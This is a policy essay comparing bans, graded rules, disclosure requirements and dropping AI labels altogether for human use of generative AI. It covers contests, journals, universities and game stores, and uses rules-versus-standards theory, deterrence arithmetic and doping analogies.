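*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Law-makers decide a rule's content before people act, while whoever judges the act decides a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because people have to predict how a judge will apply them and the judge then has to work out the answer.

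Suppose a detailed rule on AI takes 200 hours to write and a standard such as "no substantial AI use" takes 20. If applying the standard takes the entrant and organisers a combined 15 minutes longer per entry than applying the rule, the rule saves time overall once there are more than 720 entries (180 ÷ 0.25). A contest with 100 entries would spend less time under the standard. A journal with 10,000 submissions would save a net 2,320 hours under the rule.

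Kaplow separates whether a law settles cases in advance from whether it is simple or complex. A flat ban is simple and a list that exempts grammar correction, requires disclosure of rewriting and forbids generated evidence is complex, but both can settle cases in advance. Graded rules are therefore not always vague, although many include a standard such as "extensive" for the uses their drafters could not list.

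| Institution | How often similar cases recur | Who needs advice | Who decides | What Kaplow's analysis favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contest | Rarely | Amateurs without a lawyer | Volunteers, once a year | A borrowed rule, or a standard with quick answers to questions |
| Journal | Daily, for language editing | Authors in many countries | Editors who know the subject | Rules for common uses, judgment for rare ones |
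| Copyright registry | Often, but works vary greatly | Artists and their lawyers | Trained examiners, then courts | A simple disclosure rule and a standard for authorship |
| Regulator | Constantly | Companies designing software | Officials and courts, often much later | Detailed rules and examples issued in advance |

A small contest is the hardest case because it has few disputes, which favours a standard, but its entrants can't easily get advice on what the standard means. Copying another organisation's rule would save it the work of writing its own. Computer science conferences already do this: Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosure policies at 35 of 65 conferences, and 29 of those borrowed closely from a professional society's policy. Copying also spreads omissions, since none of the societies specified what details a disclosure should contain.

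Regulators have the strongest reason to write detailed rules, because a company can't consult an official about each photograph its users edit. The European Commission's lists of exempt and covered edits provide some of that detail.

### Fifteen cases at twenty universities

University rules on student work offer a rare test of how consistently written policies classify the same conduct. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied the published policies of 20 Australian universities to 15 invented cases. In one, a student used AI for an outline and disclosed it, although the assignment banned AI. All 20 universities' rules clearly prohibited this. When the assignment did not mention AI, the rules at 11 of the 20 gave no supportable answer on whether the same disclosed outline was allowed.

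The policies differed most on a student who disclosed that AI had rewritten her language and on one who disclosed a single AI-drafted paragraph. In each case, five universities clearly prohibited the use, five permitted it with conditions, eight treated it as a possible breach, and the other two gave no clear answer.

The unanimous result gives limited support to the claim that bans are clear, because the assignment already prohibited what the student did, so agreement was almost guaranteed. Poudyal also tested documents, so the result does not show that a university could discover the outline. Even the documents were hard to interpret, and a second person who independently classified a quarter of the combinations agreed with the first classification only 57% of the time.

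Policies without a flat ban could also be clear if they had a default. Curtin University's guidance required written permission for AI use and left only one of the 15 cases unresolved. RMIT University referred students to their course instructions but did not say what applied if those instructions didn't cover AI use, which left ten cases unresolved. Contest organisers could avoid much of this ambiguity by adding one sentence that states whether a use they haven't mentioned is allowed.

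Poudyal's cases also show that disclosure and permission are separate questions, because a student can honestly report something that the rules forbid. For the rewriting and the AI paragraph, removing the disclosure left the classification unchanged at 14 of 20 universities.

### How a ban and a disclosure rule affect concealment

People still need a reason to obey a clear rule. Under a ban, a contest entrant can either avoid AI or use it and hide it. Suppose AI would benefit her by *g*, in time saved and a better chance of winning. She gains by using it secretly whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *e*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *e* is her loss if she is exposed.

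If the gain is £600, the chance of being caught is 5% and exposure would cost £4,000, the expected penalty is only £200. Concealment leaves her £400 better off on average than using no AI. To change that, the organisers would have to raise the chance of detection above 15% or the cost of exposure above £12,000.

A disclosure rule gives her a third option, to report her AI use and lose *d* with the judges. Reporting it is better for her than concealing it if *p* × *e* is greater than *d*, and *d* may be much smaller than the whole benefit of using AI.

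| Rule | Chance of being caught | Use AI and disclose | Use AI and conceal | Best choice for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5% | Disqualified | +£400 | Conceal |
| Ban | 20% | Disqualified | −£200 | Use no AI |
| Disclosure, costing £150 | 5% | +£450 | +£400 | Disclose |
| Disclosure, costing £300 | 5% | +£300 | +£400 | Conceal |
| Disclosure, costing £300 | 20% | +£300 | −£200 | Disclose |
| Disclosure, costing £700 | 20% | −£100 | −£200 | Use no AI |

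In the last row, honesty costs more than AI is worth, so the disclosure rule works like a ban.

Higher penalties also do more harm to honest entrants who are wrongly convicted. If a contest wrongly convicts 1% of entrants who used no AI, a £12,000 penalty costs entrants in that group an average of £120 each. Wrongful convictions also weaken the deterrent, because entrants who avoid AI can still be penalised. If the contest catches 5% of AI users and convicts 1% of innocent entrants, using AI raises the risk of a penalty by only four percentage points, so the penalty would have to exceed £15,000 to deter it.

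*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) builds a fuller model of a platform such as YouTube, where creators can avoid AI, use it openly or hide it. Viewers value labelled AI work less, and value it less still if the platform catches the creator hiding it. Suppose a piece is worth 100 without a label and 50 with one. The paper's charts use a 60% chance of detecting hidden AI use and a further one-fifth cut in the labelled value after exposure, to 40. A creator who hides AI use can then expect 64 (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40) instead of 50 from disclosing, so the platform needs an extra penalty of more than about 23 on those it catches to make disclosure the better choice.

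In this model, mandatory disclosure increases the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate, and it always reduces the creators' total profit. As AI work improves, the platform's best penalty eventually falls to zero, because labels and penalties reduce the value of work that viewers would otherwise enjoy.

That last result doesn't apply to a literary prize, which doesn't try to maximise advertising revenue. Wu and colleagues also assume that detection is right more than half the time and that creators can clear wrongly flagged human work without losing anything. The first assumption is too optimistic when a writer has used a chatbot's draft and then discarded it. The second is wrong for literary prizes, since the Caine Prize winner spent a month under suspicion.

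Disclosing AI use on a co-authored paper need not reveal which author used it, so it should be less embarrassing for each of them. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) therefore predicts that papers disclosing AI use should have more authors on average. But in the raw data on economics working papers, solo authors disclosed more often than teams of any size. Solo authors may simply have used AI more, since the data can't separate willingness to disclose from actual use.

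### What doping limits can and can't teach

Sport has long set numerical limits on a continuum. The World Anti-Doping Agency lets athletes inhale up to 1,600 micrograms of the asthma drug salbutamol in 24 hours, with lower limits for shorter periods. More than 1,000 nanograms per millilitre in an athlete's urine counts as a positive test, unless she proves in a controlled study that a permitted dose caused it. The limit works even if there is no moral difference between 999 and 1,001 nanograms, because laboratories can measure the same quantity in every athlete and an athlete with an unusual metabolism can challenge the result.

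Anti-doping rules also include something close to an any-stage ban. Athletes may not take anabolic steroids even when training months before a race, because the muscle they gain may remain after the drug has left the body. Contest organizers could similarly argue that a chatbot's plot idea still benefits a novel after the writer has deleted the chat.

The comparison with doping rules fails mainly on measurement, because AI help has no unit like the nanogram. Word counts are a poor substitute, since a chatbot can supply a novel's whole plot in fifty words, and a detector's percentage changes with the size of the passages it scores. Officials can test athletes without warning during training, but a novelist's deleted chat leaves nothing in the manuscript to test. A contest that adopted a 10% limit would therefore lack the tests that doping rules rely on.

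### The case for any-stage bans

The best practical argument for a ban is that people can comply before they start work. An entrant who never opens a chatbot doesn't have to estimate what share of her plot came from it, and the organisers don't have to dispute whether it was 4% or 6%. A ban also has no percentage limit that entrants could bargain to raise each year.

A ban also suits people who object to how developers trained the models. If training on artists' work without consent was wrong, someone may reasonably refuse to benefit from it at all, as the 19 festival jurors did. A graded rule can't satisfy them, because it allows small uses.

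Critics can reply that a ban is clear only to people who know which of their tools use generative AI. A ban also poorly matches the objection to training on unlicensed work. It excludes a model trained entirely on licensed pictures, but may still let a studio use an ordinary chatbot for its accounts. And where detection is unlikely, a ban mostly restrains honest people, who must compete without a useful tool against people who still use it.

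Defenders can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that entrants usually can't check what a model was trained on, so a ban that also covers some models with unobjectionable training data may be the only practical kind. A rule that is hard to enforce can still guide people who want to follow it, as rules against ghostwriting do. Such a rule works best in a small community whose members already share the objection, and worst in an open contest with a large prize.

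### The case for graded rules

Graded rules can forbid only the uses of AI that they are meant to prevent. A medical journal, for example, can let a surgeon correct her English with AI but forbid her to generate an X-ray. Graded rules also give honest users a permitted way to use AI, so the threat of exposure doesn't have to outweigh all the benefits of AI. Most of the 55 institutional policy documents reviewed in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) permit AI under conditions. This shows what institutions find acceptable, but not whether people obey the rules.

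Several systems sort AI use by task rather than by percentage. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes GAIDeT, which classifies the tasks an author delegated and the human oversight each needs, and DAISY, a form that authors complete by category of use. Amazon's self-publishing service requires disclosure of "AI-generated" content but not "AI-assisted" content, according to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026).

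One objection is that these categories shift the dispute to which category a work belongs in. A writer who wants to avoid disclosure will call her book AI-assisted. The EU's drafters abandoned a similar distinction. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* points out that authors often judge for themselves whether their use crosses the disclosure threshold. An honest author may report a corrected comma while a careless one reports nothing.

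More precise forms would help settle honest disagreements, but they would not prevent lying. The same paper proposes giving peer reviewers approved AI tools that log their use, so that a conference can check a record instead of guessing from the style of a review. Logging is practical when the institution supplies the tool. A novelist working at home for three years is unlikely to accept it, and she could still use another chatbot on her phone.

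### The case for dropping the category

In a November 2025 post, Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, argued that AI tags make no sense in game stores because AI "will be involved in nearly all future production" (reproduced in Stevivor's *Epic’s Tim Sweeney wants Steam to drop its “Made with AI” tags*). He accepted that the tags are relevant to art exhibits, where authorship matters, and to marketplaces where buyers need to know what rights they are getting.

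By 2026 Sweeney was also arguing that the tag does serious harm, calling it a "Scarlet Letter" that attracts a "hater community trying to kill the game" (Video Games Chronicle, *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam to make studios*). Research by Game Oracle, reported by Outlook Respawn, provides some evidence of a penalty. Games with Steam's AI notice had up to 53% fewer user reviews, a rough proxy for sales. But the notice may not have caused the gap, since the games may also have differed in quality or budget. Sweeney has said that the tags hurt small developers, according to GamesRadar+, whereas Game Oracle found a stronger backlash against larger, established studios.

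Even limited use of AI can start an argument. Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) recounts how players were upset after the remake's Steam page disclosed AI tools for "some early exploration" and temporary development work. If none of that material shipped, Steam's revised form probably didn't require the notice, so the studio may have drawn criticism for disclosing more than it had to.

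Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* replies that customers should be able to make informed purchases. It notes that Epic is building AI into its Unreal Engine 6, which gives Sweeney an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Sweeney's two complaints are in tension. If players avoid labelled games, the label gives them information they care about, which a shampoo brand would not. His first argument could still become correct. About a third of new Steam games carried the notice in mid-2026, so it still distinguished some games from others. If 98% carried it, a plain tag would give buyers almost no information, and only the description of what the AI did would be worth reading. Anti-doping officials faced a similar problem with caffeine, which athletes drink in ordinary coffee, and removed their limit on it in 2004.

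Rules can also drop the category by regulating the harm directly, as the language-processing conference ACL did with invented references. A journal could treat faked images and copied text the same way. In Poudyal's cases, 16 of the 20 universities' policies did not settle the case of a student who found sources with AI and then checked them. When the student submitted fabricated references instead, all but one did, because existing rules on honesty already applied.

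This works well where only the finished work matters, and honest authors wouldn't have to explain that they used a grammar checker. It can't replace a rule about AI where the institution rewards human effort. A chess tournament can't ignore computer help just because the moves are good, and a prize for illustrators may not want to reward an excellent picture that no person drew. The US Copyright Office can't ignore AI use either, because it has to know which parts a person wrote before it can register them.
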